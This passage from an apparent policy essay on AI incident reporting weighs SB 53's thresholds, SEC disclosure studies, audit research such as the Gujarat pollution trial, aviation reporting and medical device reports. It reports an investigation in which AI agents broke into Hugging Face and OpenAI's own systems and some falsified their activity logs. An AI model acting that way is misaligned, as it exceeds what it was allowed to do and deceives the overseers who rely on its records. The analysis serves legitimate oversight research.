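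SB 53 has size lines as well as harm lines. A company becomes a frontier developer when it trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, or starts to train one that it intends to take past that amount. The revenue line for large developers applies to the previous calendar year and includes affiliates. Companies have more room to manage some of these numbers than others:

| Line | Who produces the number | Room to manage it |
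|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations | The developer, which plans the training run | Large, for a developer near the line |
| $500 million revenue | The developer's accountants | Some, through the timing of sales |
| A death or bodily injury | Doctors, police, coroners | Little over the injury, more over its cause |
| More than 50 people | Hospitals and public officials | Some, over which injuries are serious and belong to one incident |
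| More than $1 billion damage | Victims, insurers and the developer | Large, because it requires an estimate |

The computing threshold is the easiest to manage because a developer decides how much computing to use before training starts. It could plan a run of 9 × 10^25 operations, 10% below the threshold, and would have no duty to report incidents under the Act if it had never trained a model with more. Better training methods may let it stay below the threshold without losing much performance. The leading labs are already well above it, so this option matters mostly to newer companies and those that build cheaper models.

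A company can also manage its revenue, for instance by delaying a contract from December to January, but few developers are likely to do this to stay under $500 million. They would avoid the fines and the duty to publish a safety framework, but would still have to report incidents. Investors usually reward a growing company for reporting more revenue, and a fast-growing developer would pass the threshold a year later anyway. Splitting sales between subsidiaries wouldn't help, because affiliates' revenue counts toward the threshold.

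The harm thresholds give developers more discretion over how to group and value harm than over whether somebody was hurt. SB 53 counts harm "arising from a single incident". Suppose an AI agent breaks into 40 companies over a month and causes $30 million of property damage at each. The total of $1.2 billion is above the threshold if the break-ins count as one incident, but each is far below it if they count as 40. The developer will make the first decision on how to count them. It can also leave out any fall in share prices, because the law excludes loss of equity value from property damage.

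Companies and their trade associations can also try to change a threshold before it becomes law. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written shortly before the bill passed, lists changes that legislators made to address opponents' concerns. They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, limited some types of incident to those that cause actual harm, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030. These changes may have been sensible compromises, but a developer with $300 million in revenue no longer needs to adjust its revenue to stay below the threshold, and no statistical test would reveal that the threshold had moved.

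### Why a bunching test will not work on AI incidents

Too few incidents occur near any of these thresholds to show whether developers are shifting them. Suppose developers shift half of the events that belong just above a threshold, as in the outage example, so that three-quarters of all nearby events end up on the favourable side. With the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, a researcher would need about 23 events near the threshold to have an 80% chance of detecting the shift. For California's casualty threshold, that means about 23 separate disasters, each with around 50 people dead or seriously injured. Even if developers shifted every such event, it would be hard to detect from a few cases. Four events near a threshold would all fall on the favourable side by chance one time in 16.

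A bunching test also needs data from both sides of a threshold. Public companies publish small losses as well as small profits, and airlines record every delay. California's AI developers don't have to report events below the threshold, so a researcher could look for a shortage of reports just above it but not for the matching excess below. Researchers can tell that the Hugging Face breach fell below California's threshold only because the public learned of it in other ways. Cal OES's yearly summary probably won't help either, since it combines the incidents and doesn't have to give the size of each.

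The reporting test for deception by a model uses the word "materially" rather than a number, so reports cannot bunch around a numerical cutoff.

The test might be possible if developers had to file a brief report whenever an agent used a password it was not given, and also recorded how long each access lasted. If they had to file a full report only for access longer than ten minutes, a researcher could check for an excess of cases lasting just under ten minutes.

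### Materiality and what companies tell investors

Under American securities law, what public companies must tell investors already depends on whether it is "material". Information is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. For an uncertain event, a company weighs both its probability and its possible size. A 10% chance of losing $500 million has an expected cost of $50 million, which matters a great deal to a company that earns $200 million a year and very little to one that earns $100 billion.

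Auditors often use 5% of profit as a rough guide to when an error in the accounts is material. For those two companies, that is $10 million and $5 billion. The guide was made for accounting errors, so it does not settle whether a company must disclose an incident, but it shows how much a threshold can depend on the reporting company's size. An AI failure costly enough to alarm a small company's investors may be immaterial at a large one, even if it hurts just as many people.

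Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, examined how often AI incidents appear in companies' filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They started with 1,389 incidents from 2019 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection based on media reports. They matched 307 to 21 listed American companies, including 86 to Alphabet, 81 to Meta, 36 to Tesla and 35 to Microsoft. Another 243 involved private companies, which don't make such filings.

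For each incident, the researchers searched the company's annual, quarterly and current reports for the following 12 months and recorded the most specific disclosure they found:

| What the filings contained | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| A resulting lawsuit or investigation, without the incident | 3 | 1.0% |
| General language about the same technology or type of harm | 278 | 90.6% |
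| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

Even the general language matched both the technology and the type of harm involved in only 84 of the 278 cases. For instance, a company might warn that chatbots can make errors after its own chatbot had encouraged self-harm.

Money and lawsuits seem to explain which incidents companies disclosed. One of the four was the failure of Zillow's algorithm-driven business of buying and selling homes, which cost the company about $304 million to wind down. Two were at General Motors, where one disclosure included a $478 million restructuring adjustment for Cruise. The fourth was at Meta, whose disclosure named a lawsuit. None of the 57 errors by generative AI, and none of the 70 incidents of misinformation or other harmful content, led to a disclosure of the incident or its legal consequences.

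Companies were not clearly more likely to disclose incidents that caused more serious harm. They disclosed the incident or its legal consequences in 2 of the 42 severe cases (about 5%) and 4 of the 215 limited ones (about 2%). With so few disclosures, the study could have reliably detected a difference only if the rate for severe cases had been at least about 13%.

### Disputes over the coding

The count of four depends partly on judgement. A second coder independently classified 68 of the incidents and agreed with the first on 85% of them. Of the ten disagreements, four concerned whether the company had made any substantive disclosure at all. The category for legal consequences was particularly unreliable. The first coder put three incidents there, but the second put one of them in each of the other three categories.

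The researchers reviewed those three and decided that General Motors had specifically identified the incident in one of them, which concerned its OnStar Smart Driver programme. That raised the number of identified incidents from four to five and left two in the legal category. If those two were only general language, the number of substantive disclosures would fall from seven to five. The share of incidents that received a substantive disclosure is therefore between 1.6% and 2.3%.

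The coders also disagreed about which company some incidents belonged to. They chose the same company for 82.5% of a sample of 80 incidents that included the hardest cases. None of the disagreements involved an incident that the first coder had classed as disclosed, and removing the disputed cases hardly changed the result.

A keyword search can also miss an indirectly worded disclosure. To check, the researchers read all the relevant filings for 40 incidents classified as undisclosed and found no missed disclosures. With a sample of that size, the miss rate could still be up to about 7%. If the search had missed disclosures at that rate among the 300 incidents classified as undisclosed, the true number of disclosures would be about 29, or 9% of the total. The coding disputes therefore affect the exact figure but not the conclusion that disclosure was rare.

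### Why silence in the filings does not show rule-breaking

Chincholikar and Chawla stress that their result does not show that any company broke the law. No general American rule required companies to report AI incidents to investors during the period. A company had to disclose an incident only if it was material or fell under another rule, and the researchers did not try to judge whether the incidents were material. They classed 215 of the 307 incidents as limited in severity, and a misleading chatbot answer will rarely affect the value of a company as large as Alphabet.

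In 22 cases the company had only hosted someone else's content or had an even looser connection to the incident. The researchers also did not search earnings calls, company blogs or press releases outside the filings, where investors may have learned of some incidents. Every incident was already public, since the database relies on media coverage, so a company could reasonably think investors didn't need to read about it again.

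These innocent explanations do not rule out strategic disclosure. A company could have known that an incident was costly and called it immaterial to avoid attention. Telling the two apart would require the company's own cost estimate, which the filings do not contain.

A larger study, *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), found a similar scarcity. It compared 1,901 incidents with the filings that companies made before and after them. Companies reported the incident themselves in only 33 cases, or 1.7%. Both studies use the AI Incident Database and partly overlap, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if their data were independent.

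Allmendinger and colleagues also applied an easier test, whether the company had ever disclosed the relevant type of risk. In half of the cases it had not. Companies had disclosed the risk type for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society as a whole, such as disinformation. This difference fits the legal standard, because a crash can lead to a recall or a lawsuit against the company, while the harm from disinformation falls mainly on other people. A company can therefore follow the rule honestly and still leave most of the harm out of its disclosures.

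Company size may also matter. Amazon had disclosed the relevant risk before only 8 of its 150 incidents, and Apple before 12 of 72. The researchers suggest that a single incident may be too small to matter to investors in companies that large. Tesla, whose business depends much more on its driver-assistance systems, had disclosed the risk before 93% of its incidents.

Companies also rarely made a warning more specific after the event it described had happened. Of 845 incidents whose risk type the company had listed both before and after the incident, 45% led to no change in wording and 44% led only to unspecific changes. Investors could learn from the filing that a failure was possible, but usually not that it had already happened. The researchers used language models to classify the incidents and filings, but a human coder agreed closely with the models on samples of 100 each.

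*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the SEC define which AI incidents are material, much as it has separate rules for cyberattacks. Its examples include major service outages and errors that require "widespread customer remediation". A list would make it harder for a company to leave out an entire type of incident, but someone would still have to decide when an outage is major. If the SEC set a threshold in hours or customers, companies would have a new reason to stay just below it. Unlike California's casualty threshold, this one might have enough incidents on both sides for researchers to test whether companies do so.

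## Do auditors and enforcement make reports truer?

Supporters of enforcement expect outside checks to stop companies from applying definitions in their own favour. Governments have long imposed such checks on company accounts and factory pollution, and researchers have studied how they affected the reports. Most of these researchers could not tell whether the reports were accurate, so they measured how much investors trusted them. A trial in the Indian state of Gujarat did measure accuracy.

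### The same accounting rules with and without enforcement

From 2005, many countries made companies follow a common set of accounting rules, the International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS). Shares then became easier to trade in some of these countries. *Mandatory IFRS Reporting and Changes in Enforcement* (Christensen, Hail and Leuz, 2013) tests whether stricter enforcement explains this better than the new rules do.

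The researchers asked securities regulators, accountants at PwC and academics whether and when each of 56 countries had substantially changed its enforcement, for example by creating a supervisory agency or starting to review accounts proactively. Five European countries (Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the UK) did so as they adopted the rules. The researchers then compared share trading across 613,752 company-quarters between 2001 and 2009.

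One of their main measures was the gap between the prices at which a dealer will buy and sell a share. Dealers widen the gap when they suspect that the other side knows something the accounts conceal, so a narrow gap suggests that people trust the accounts. Liquidity (the ease of trading) rose by 18% to 23% in the five countries. A 20% gain would narrow a gap of 1% of the share price, the median in the sample, to about 0.8%. They found little evidence of a gain in countries that adopted the rules without changing enforcement, even those with strong legal systems.

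Some companies had chosen to use IFRS before it became mandatory, so the mandate changed little in their accounts. Their shares still became easier to trade in the European countries that tightened enforcement, but not elsewhere. Shares also became easier to trade in Japan, which tightened enforcement without adopting IFRS.

Christensen and colleagues do not claim to have isolated the effect of enforcement. The changes differed between countries, and other reforms, such as new rules for auditors, may have come at the same time. Barth and Israeli (2013), in *Disentangling mandatory IFRS reporting and changes in enforcement*, interpret the same evidence as suggesting that both enforcement and the IFRS rules had an effect. Easier trading shows that investors trusted the accounts more, but not that the accounts became more accurate.

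California, New York and Illinois will offer a similar comparison from 2027, because they use nearly the same definition of an incident and may enforce it differently. But the same few labs will file in all three states, and a lab is unlikely to report the same event candidly to one and evasively to another. Strict enforcement in one state could therefore improve the reports in all three, which would be good for the public but would leave researchers without a comparison group.

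### Inspecting the auditors

Until 2002, American audit firms reviewed one another's work. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act replaced this system with a regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms itself. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2015), in *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, used the fact that the inspections began at different times. The four largest firms had limited inspections in 2003. From 2004, firms that audited more than 100 public companies had full inspections every year, and smaller firms every three years.

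The researchers measured how much a company's share price moved in response to an earnings surprise of a given size, in the three days around the announcement. Investors who suspect that a company has inflated its profit react less to good news. After the inspections began, investors' reaction to a surprise of the same size grew by almost 20%.

Other parts of the Act could also have reassured investors, but the effect appeared among clients of small audit firms, whose first inspections rarely coincided with those provisions. The effect was also not concentrated among former clients of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, although those companies had the most reason to reassure investors regardless of what the regulator did. Two of the three researchers had held positions at the regulator, but it did not fund the study.

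In Fischer and Verrecchia's model, β is the weight investors give to a manager's report and *c* is the cost of misreporting. The manager's bias is *kβ/c*, which rises with β because the manager gains more by distorting a report that investors trust. Inspections reduce bias only if they raise *c* proportionally more than β. If an auditor signed a lab's incident reports after barely checking them, and officials trusted the reports more as a result, β would rise but *c* would not, and the bias would grow.

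Some foreign governments refused to let American audit inspectors into their countries. In 2016, Phillip Lamoreaux compared auditors in those countries with foreign auditors whom the American regulator could inspect. The inspectable auditors warned more often that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' internal controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of earnings management. These measures are closer to measuring truth than share prices are, though countries that turn inspectors away may differ in other ways.

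### Manipulation that moves elsewhere

But in 2008, Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys found that accrual management at American companies increased from 1987 until the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, then fell significantly, while real-activity management declined before the Act and increased after it. After the Act, companies that only just reached an important earnings target also relied less on accounting estimates and more on real changes to the business than similar companies had before.

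The pattern fits the survey by Graham and colleagues, in which far more executives would cut spending than alter an accounting assumption.

Researchers cannot observe real-activity management directly, so they look for unusual spending, cash flow and production. Production matters because accountants spread fixed costs over every unit made and deduct each unit's share from profit only when it is sold. Suppose a factory has fixed costs of $1 million and sells 10,000 units a year. If it makes 10,000 units, each carries $100 of those costs, and the full $1 million counts against this year's profit. If it makes 20,000, each carries $50, and only $500,000 counts this year. The other $500,000 is recorded as part of the value of the unsold goods, so profit rises by $500,000 with no increase in sales.

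These measures can mislead because "unusual" depends on a statistical model of what a normal company would have done. A company that ends a failed research project looks the same as one that cuts research to reach a profit target. In 2020, Cohen and colleagues tested the standard measures of real-activity management and found that they signalled manipulation too often. The Act also applied to nearly all public companies at about the same time, just after a stock market crash and a series of scandals, so some of the change might have happened without it.

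The risk of displacement is still serious for AI incident reports, because a lab controls how hard it looks for incidents. In the earlier example of a company with 100 events, a neutral reader would have classed 24 as reportable, not 18. Suppose an auditor now makes the company classify events neutrally and file every report, and the company responds by monitoring less:

| | No audit | Audit | Audit, with less monitoring |
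|---|---|---|---|
| True events | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Detected | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| Classed as reportable | 18 | 24 | 16 |
| Filed | 16 | 24 | 16 |

The count returns to 16, and every report would pass the audit. But the company now misses 60 events instead of 40 and cannot fix the causes of those it misses, so the public may be less safe than before the audit. An auditor who reads only the filed reports would not notice this, so an audit has to cover the monitoring as well.

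### The Gujarat trial

In Gujarat, researchers could compare auditors' reports with factories' actual pollution. Since 1996, the state has required its more polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits the factory for about a day in each of three seasons, measures its air and water pollution, and sends the readings to the state regulator.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a system in which each plant chose and paid its own auditor. An audit firm could not serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed inaccurate reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, when a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the required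 samples. The regulator thought the reports were useless and gave them little more than a formal review.

With the regulator's agreement, the researchers changed the system for about half of 473 plants, which they chose at random, during 2009 and 2010. The other plants kept the old system. The reform had four parts:

- **Assignment**: The researchers drew an auditor for each plant at random, and the plant had to accept the result.
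- **Payment**: A central fund paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- **Back-checks**: Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to measure a random 20% of the readings again, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would check.
- **Pay for accuracy**: In the second year, the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

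For each pollutant, the researchers scored accuracy by subtracting the back-check reading from the auditor's reading and dividing by the standard deviation of the back-checks. For example, if the auditor's reading was 140, the back-check reading was 220, and the standard deviation was 80, the score was −1. They averaged the scores for water and air pollutants separately, then averaged the two results.

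Near the end of the second year, the colleges also measured pollution at a sample of plants under the old system. The auditors of those plants did not expect these checks, and the results did not affect their pay, so the researchers could measure how honest ordinary audits were.

### What happened to the reports

The ordinary audits were largely false. For particulates (fine particles in smoke), auditors reported that 73% of plants emitted between 75% and 100% of the legal limit. The back-checks found only 19% of plants in that range and 59% above the limit.

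The back-checks were needed to prove this, because the bunching could also have arisen if plants had cleaned up just enough to comply, or if the regulator had set the limit at a level that suited them. In either case, the back-checks would have bunched below the limit too, and they did not. Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors reported, probably because writing down a figure just under the limit was cheaper than measuring and documenting a very low one.

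The reform removed most of the false reporting:

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| All pollutants: readings within the limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | about 67% |
| All pollutants: readings within the limit, according to back-checks | 55.7% | about 61.5% |
| Gap between the two | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |
| Particulates: auditors' readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
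| Particulates: back-check readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

The gap shrank by 81%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported compliance less often at the reformed plants, where their pay no longer depended on pleasing the plant. So the improvement did not come simply from hiring more honest people.

Duflo and colleagues cannot say how much each part of the reform contributed, because they introduced the first three together. The fourth, pay for accuracy, started a year later. The pollution that auditors reported at the reformed plants jumped at that point, which suggests that this pay had an effect of its own. The researchers argue that the parts depend on each other. An auditor who is paid more but never checked can still invent readings. Back-checks do little if plants can still choose the most lenient auditor. A randomly assigned auditor whose fee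 is too small will still skip taking samples.

The reform did not lead more plants to submit audits. About 70% of plants under the reform submitted them each year, compared with 74% of the other plants in the first year and 64% in the second, and neither difference was statistically significant. The researchers found signs that especially dirty plants under the old system tended not to submit. The reform therefore made the submitted reports more accurate but did not reduce the number of missing ones. Unreported incidents may be the larger problem for AI, and even excellent auditing of the reports that are submitted would leave them unreported.

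### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants, mainly because they discharged cleaner water. Air pollution did not fall significantly. A few very dirty plants in the other group account for part of the difference. When the researchers limited the influence of the most extreme readings, the reduction fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The researchers had reason to think those readings were genuine, since the plants had long records of violations.

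The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the improvement came from the dirtiest plants. Those plants had the most reason to improve because they faced the harshest penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where its inspectors found pollution at up to 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where they found it above ten times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest audit, so it had little reason to spend money on cleaner water.

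The lower water pollution probably reflected a lasting change, because the final measurements came months after the last audit visit. Plants knew the audit dates in advance and might have run their filters only on those days, displacing their pollution as companies apparently did with earnings management.

The trial lasted only two years, and over a longer period plants might have found ways to bribe the staff who did the back-checks. The researchers tentatively estimate the cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300.

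The penalty result means that more accurate reports won't necessarily make AI labs safer. If California learned of more incidents but fined nobody, labs might report honestly and change nothing else. Cruise lost far more from the suspension of its permits than from its fines, which suggests that the most severe sanction matters most.

### Who has to check AI labs

California twice came close to requiring independent audits. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required annual audits of leading AI companies' safety practices, according to Mission Local. In July 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed adding annual audits to SB 53. Auditors would have checked whether developers followed their own safety protocols, which had to include procedures for monitoring incidents. The committee set a 2030 start date to give the young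 AI auditing industry time to grow. Legislators had dropped the requirement by September.

The July bill would also have required developers to disclose any limits they placed on outside assessors or on what those assessors could tell the public. By September, according to the same committee's summary, the bill required large developers to disclose only how much third-party evaluators had been involved in assessing catastrophic risk. A developer can now report that outsiders examined a model without disclosing those limits.

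Neither New York nor Illinois has yet tested a lab's reports under its law. New York's oversight unit could do for incident reports what the audit regulator does for company audits, but only if it examines labs' records as well as their filings.

The European Union's AI Act goes further by letting the AI Office, under Article 92, evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The office can do this if a developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance or if it is investigating a systemic risk, and it can demand access to the model and its source code. The appointed experts would work for the regulator, as the auditors in the reformed Gujarat system did in effect.

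The EU's code of practice also calls for independent outsiders to evaluate signatories' riskiest models, unless a similar model has already proved safe enough or the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator. But the developer appoints the evaluators, who test the model and do not check whether the developer has reported its incidents accurately.

### The terms of the OpenAI investigation

The best-known outside investigation of an AI incident was voluntary. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research investigate. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation.

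OpenAI set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and the researchers focused on the final week. This left out earlier incidents during training and a later episode in which agents compromised OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI had described both at a security conference.

The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six concerned the agents: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and how they worked together. The seventh, added at OpenAI's request, was whether the design of the test had contributed to the misbehaviour. All other questions were out of scope, including OpenAI's safeguards, its handling of the problem, how far the security breach extended, whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern and how training had produced the behaviour.

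METR had earlier published a list of questions that an investigation should answer. According to The Decoder, one was which safeguards were active at the time. Six of the seven agreed questions closely resembled items on METR's list, but some of the items left out could have reflected badly on OpenAI's management.

OpenAI paid no fee, in line with METR's usual policy, but gave the researchers free use of its models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the evidence. They could request data and interview staff, but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI twice invited them back and gave them more data after they raised questions about the data or pointed out gaps.

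OpenAI could also remove any nonpublic information from the published text, except METR's description of the scope and terms of the work. OpenAI limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, compared with more than 100 in the private version. It also commented on emphasis and tone, and METR made some changes in response. METR stated that, apart from the removals noted in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions.

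### How far the comparison with Gujarat holds

These terms share some features with the old system in Gujarat:

| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, reformed | METR at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the investigator | The plant | A random draw | OpenAI, by agreement with METR |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund | No fee, but OpenAI supplied model use |
| Who set the scope | The state | The state | OpenAI set the dates, and both sides agreed the questions |
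| Who repeated the measurements | Nobody | Engineering colleges, for 20% of readings | Nobody |

In both Gujarat's old system and the OpenAI investigation, the investigator also needed the company's goodwill to get more work of the same kind. METR's researchers say they knew a harsh report "might incentivize AI developers not to bring external researchers in", and that this affected some of their decisions during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. A Gujarat auditor who wanted to work for the same plant again faced a cruder version of this pressure.

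But the comparison fails on the most important point, because auditors in Gujarat invented readings and there is no evidence that METR reported anything false. Its report describes hundreds of agents joining an attack and some of them falsifying parts of their own activity logs, which a compliant auditor would be unlikely to publish. METR also disclosed the report's limits, and outsiders could not have criticised them otherwise. The risk in the OpenAI case is that true answers to seven questions will give people a better impression of the company than answers to ten would have.

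Gujarat's government also had more bargaining power than METR. The state's plants had to be audited, so the government could change the terms of the audits. OpenAI could have refused any investigation, so the public might have learned less if METR had insisted on examining the company's safeguards. Only a legal duty to accept an investigator would remove the option to refuse.

Legislators could copy parts of the reform. A public authority could choose the investigators, pay them from a levy on all labs, and set the dates and questions. A second team could recheck a sample of the logs if the law required labs to keep them. To test whether a lab was looking hard enough for incidents, an inspector could secretly stage a harmless one there and see whether the lab reported it. This would adapt an idea from the economist David Rahman, mentioned by Duflo and colleagues, of testing monitors by secretly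 changing something and seeing whether they report it.

Random assignment would be harder to copy for AI labs. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, all with certified staff who measured the same pollutants by the same methods. Few organisations can investigate a frontier lab, and each would need time to learn how the lab's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor has a lot to learn about each client. That would save effort but also give the lab and its investigator more time to become dependent on each other.

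## Do penalties and publicity suppress reports?

In Gujarat, better audits made the submitted reports more accurate but did not increase their number. Supporters of protected reporting blame missing reports largely on fear of punishment, often citing American aviation, where pilots and other staff send the government thousands of accounts of mistakes and hazards every month. If they are right, more incidents should go unreported in systems with penalties or public naming, especially the most damaging ones.

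### How pilots report their own mistakes

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, hit a mountain after its crew misunderstood an air traffic control instruction and descended too early. Everyone on board died. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

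The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by creating a voluntary reporting programme. It funds the programme, but NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, has run it since 1976 as the Aviation Safety Reporting System. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) and NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describe what happens to a report:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else sends NASA an account of an unsafe event or condition. A strip on the form carries the person's name and contact details.
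2. NASA looks for crimes and accidents. It sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board and the FAA, with the names still attached.
3. Two analysts screen each report within five working days. If they find a hazard, they can alert whoever is able to fix it without identifying the reporter.
4. An analyst may phone the reporter to clarify details. NASA then returns the time-stamped strip to the reporter as a receipt and keeps no copy.
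5. Staff remove anything else that could identify the people involved, add selected reports to a public database and destroy the originals.

The FAA may not use a report, or anything derived from it, to penalise anyone unless the report concerns a crime or an accident. If the FAA learns of the same event in another way, for instance from radar, it can still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if four conditions hold. The violation must have been inadvertent. It must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The FAA must not have found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years. And the pilot must have sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it, which they can prove with the dated strip that NASA returns.

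This protection does not cover pilots who deliberately break a rule or cause an accident. Most of California's reportable AI incidents involve death, injury or enormous damage, so an AI reporting system with the same exclusions would not protect the people who reported them. Aviation is a better model for reporting near misses, which California's law mostly leaves out.

### Volume and representativeness

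The system received about 400 reports a month at first and now generally receives more than 10,000 a month, for a total of more than 2.3 million. Many people are clearly willing to report, but their reports may not be a fair sample of what goes wrong.

NASA receives several thousand reports a year of aircraft straying from their assigned altitude, but warns that it doesn't know how many such events occur. If it received 5,000 reports, the true number of events might be 9,000 or 100,000. Some groups also know more about the reporting system than others, or are more willing to use it.

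The waiver probably also skews which errors pilots report. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude on a controller's radar has a good reason to file, because the FAA may already know, but gains little legal protection by reporting a mistake that nobody else noticed. Reports may therefore be most complete for errors that somebody else could have detected.

Changes in the number of reports are just as hard to interpret. Reports fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic. In 2025, the Air Charter Safety Foundation saw reports to a separate programme decline. It suggested that safety might have improved or that employees might have become less likely to report. The aviation news service AIN (2025) considered lower participation more likely, because the number of reports to NASA had stayed high.

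Publication narrows the sample further. According to the FAA's *Business Rules*, fewer than 20% of reports enter the database, and NASA's *ASRS Database Online* states that NASA does not verify the reports. Researchers can use them to learn how cockpit misunderstandings develop, but not to calculate how often they happen.

It is also uncertain whether protection causes the high volume of reports. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 submission to the White House budget office, predicts "a significant loss of safety data" if the protections end, but does not test this. The closest thing to a test came when the FAA introduced a separate protected programme for air traffic controllers. Controllers' share of NASA's reports then rose from about 1% to about 10%, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, and officials found the reports more candid and detailed. But NASA received copies of reports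 that controllers had filed with the new programme, so easier filing could explain part of the increase.

### Injuries missing from employers' logs

American employers must keep logs of serious work injuries, which safety inspectors can demand to see. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) surveys employers every year to estimate the national total. In the mid-2000s, researchers compared the survey with state records of workers' compensation claims. BLS's *Examining the completeness of occupational injury and illness data* reports that these researchers estimated that the survey missed 20% to 70% of injuries, depending on the state and the method, while other research found only a small undercount.

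BLS reports that later work in Washington State found the survey captured about 70% of eligible claims. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occupational Health* reports similar estimates for California, at about 75%. Compensation records are also incomplete. *Analyzing Workers' Compensation Claims and Payments* cites a six-state study in which BLS missed almost 340,000 injuries that kept workers off the job, and the compensation systems missed more than 180,000. Comparing the survey with claims alone can therefore understate how many injuries the survey misses.

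Employers have a motive to leave injuries out, since a bad record can attract inspectors and raise insurance costs. But when four states interviewed employers for BLS, they heard a variety of reasons for leaving them out, and many employers were confused about what they had to record. This research doesn't show how much of the undercount comes from fear of penalties. Clearer rules might get some of the missing injuries reported without any change in penalties.

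Rewards can also suppress reports. The National Research Council warned in 1982 that workers whose pay depends on their safety record may choose not to report minor injuries. In that case the employer could honestly log what managers heard and still miss those injuries.

### Late reports on medical devices

Medical device manufacturers are a closer match for AI developers because they report on their own products. They must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 30 days of learning that a device has malfunctioned or may have contributed to a death or serious injury. Manufacturers supply more than 95% of the reports in the FDA's database, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals.

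*Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) examined 4.4 million of these reports from September 2019 to December 2022, comparing the date the manufacturer said it had learned of the event with the date the FDA received the report. According to BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, about 71% of reports arrived on time, 4.5% arrived after 31 to 180 days, and 9.1% arrived after more than 180 days. The remaining 15.5% had missing or invalid dates.

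The press release puts the number of reports that missed the deadline at more than 1.2 million. It reaches this figure only by including 685,094 reports with unusable dates, some of which may have been on time. About 600,000 reports were demonstrably late:

| Event reported | All reports | Late reports | Share late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 13,587 | 1,004 | 7.4% |
| Injury | 1,552,268 | 198,051 | 12.8% |
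| Malfunction | 2,866,693 | 401,442 | 14.0% |

Reports of deaths were late about half as often as reports of malfunctions, the opposite of what we would expect if companies mainly delayed the reports that would hurt them most. The figures by type of device are more consistent with that explanation. Among reports with usable dates, 22.4% were late for the highest-risk class of device and 6.9% for the lowest.

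Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of the late reports. That suggests problems at a few companies, such as a backlog of complaints or a decision to wait, more than a general response to the threat of fines. Everhart and colleagues could not determine the companies' motives, and they relied on dates the manufacturers supplied, so a company that misstated when it learned of an event could appear to have reported on time. The study also omits events that manufacturers never reported.

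The missing dates may be the most useful warning for AI incident reporting, because a regulator cannot enforce a deadline that runs from discovery if it accepts reports without the date of discovery, or without evidence for that date.

### Cyberattacks that companies keep quiet

Research on cyberattacks gives stronger evidence that companies hold back their worst news. *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) compared attacks that public companies disclosed with attacks that they withheld until outsiders discovered them. Share prices fell by about 0.7% when a company disclosed an attack itself, and by about 3.6% in the month when outsiders discovered one that it had withheld. If the company had withheld the attack for at least 14 days, the fall was about 4.8%.

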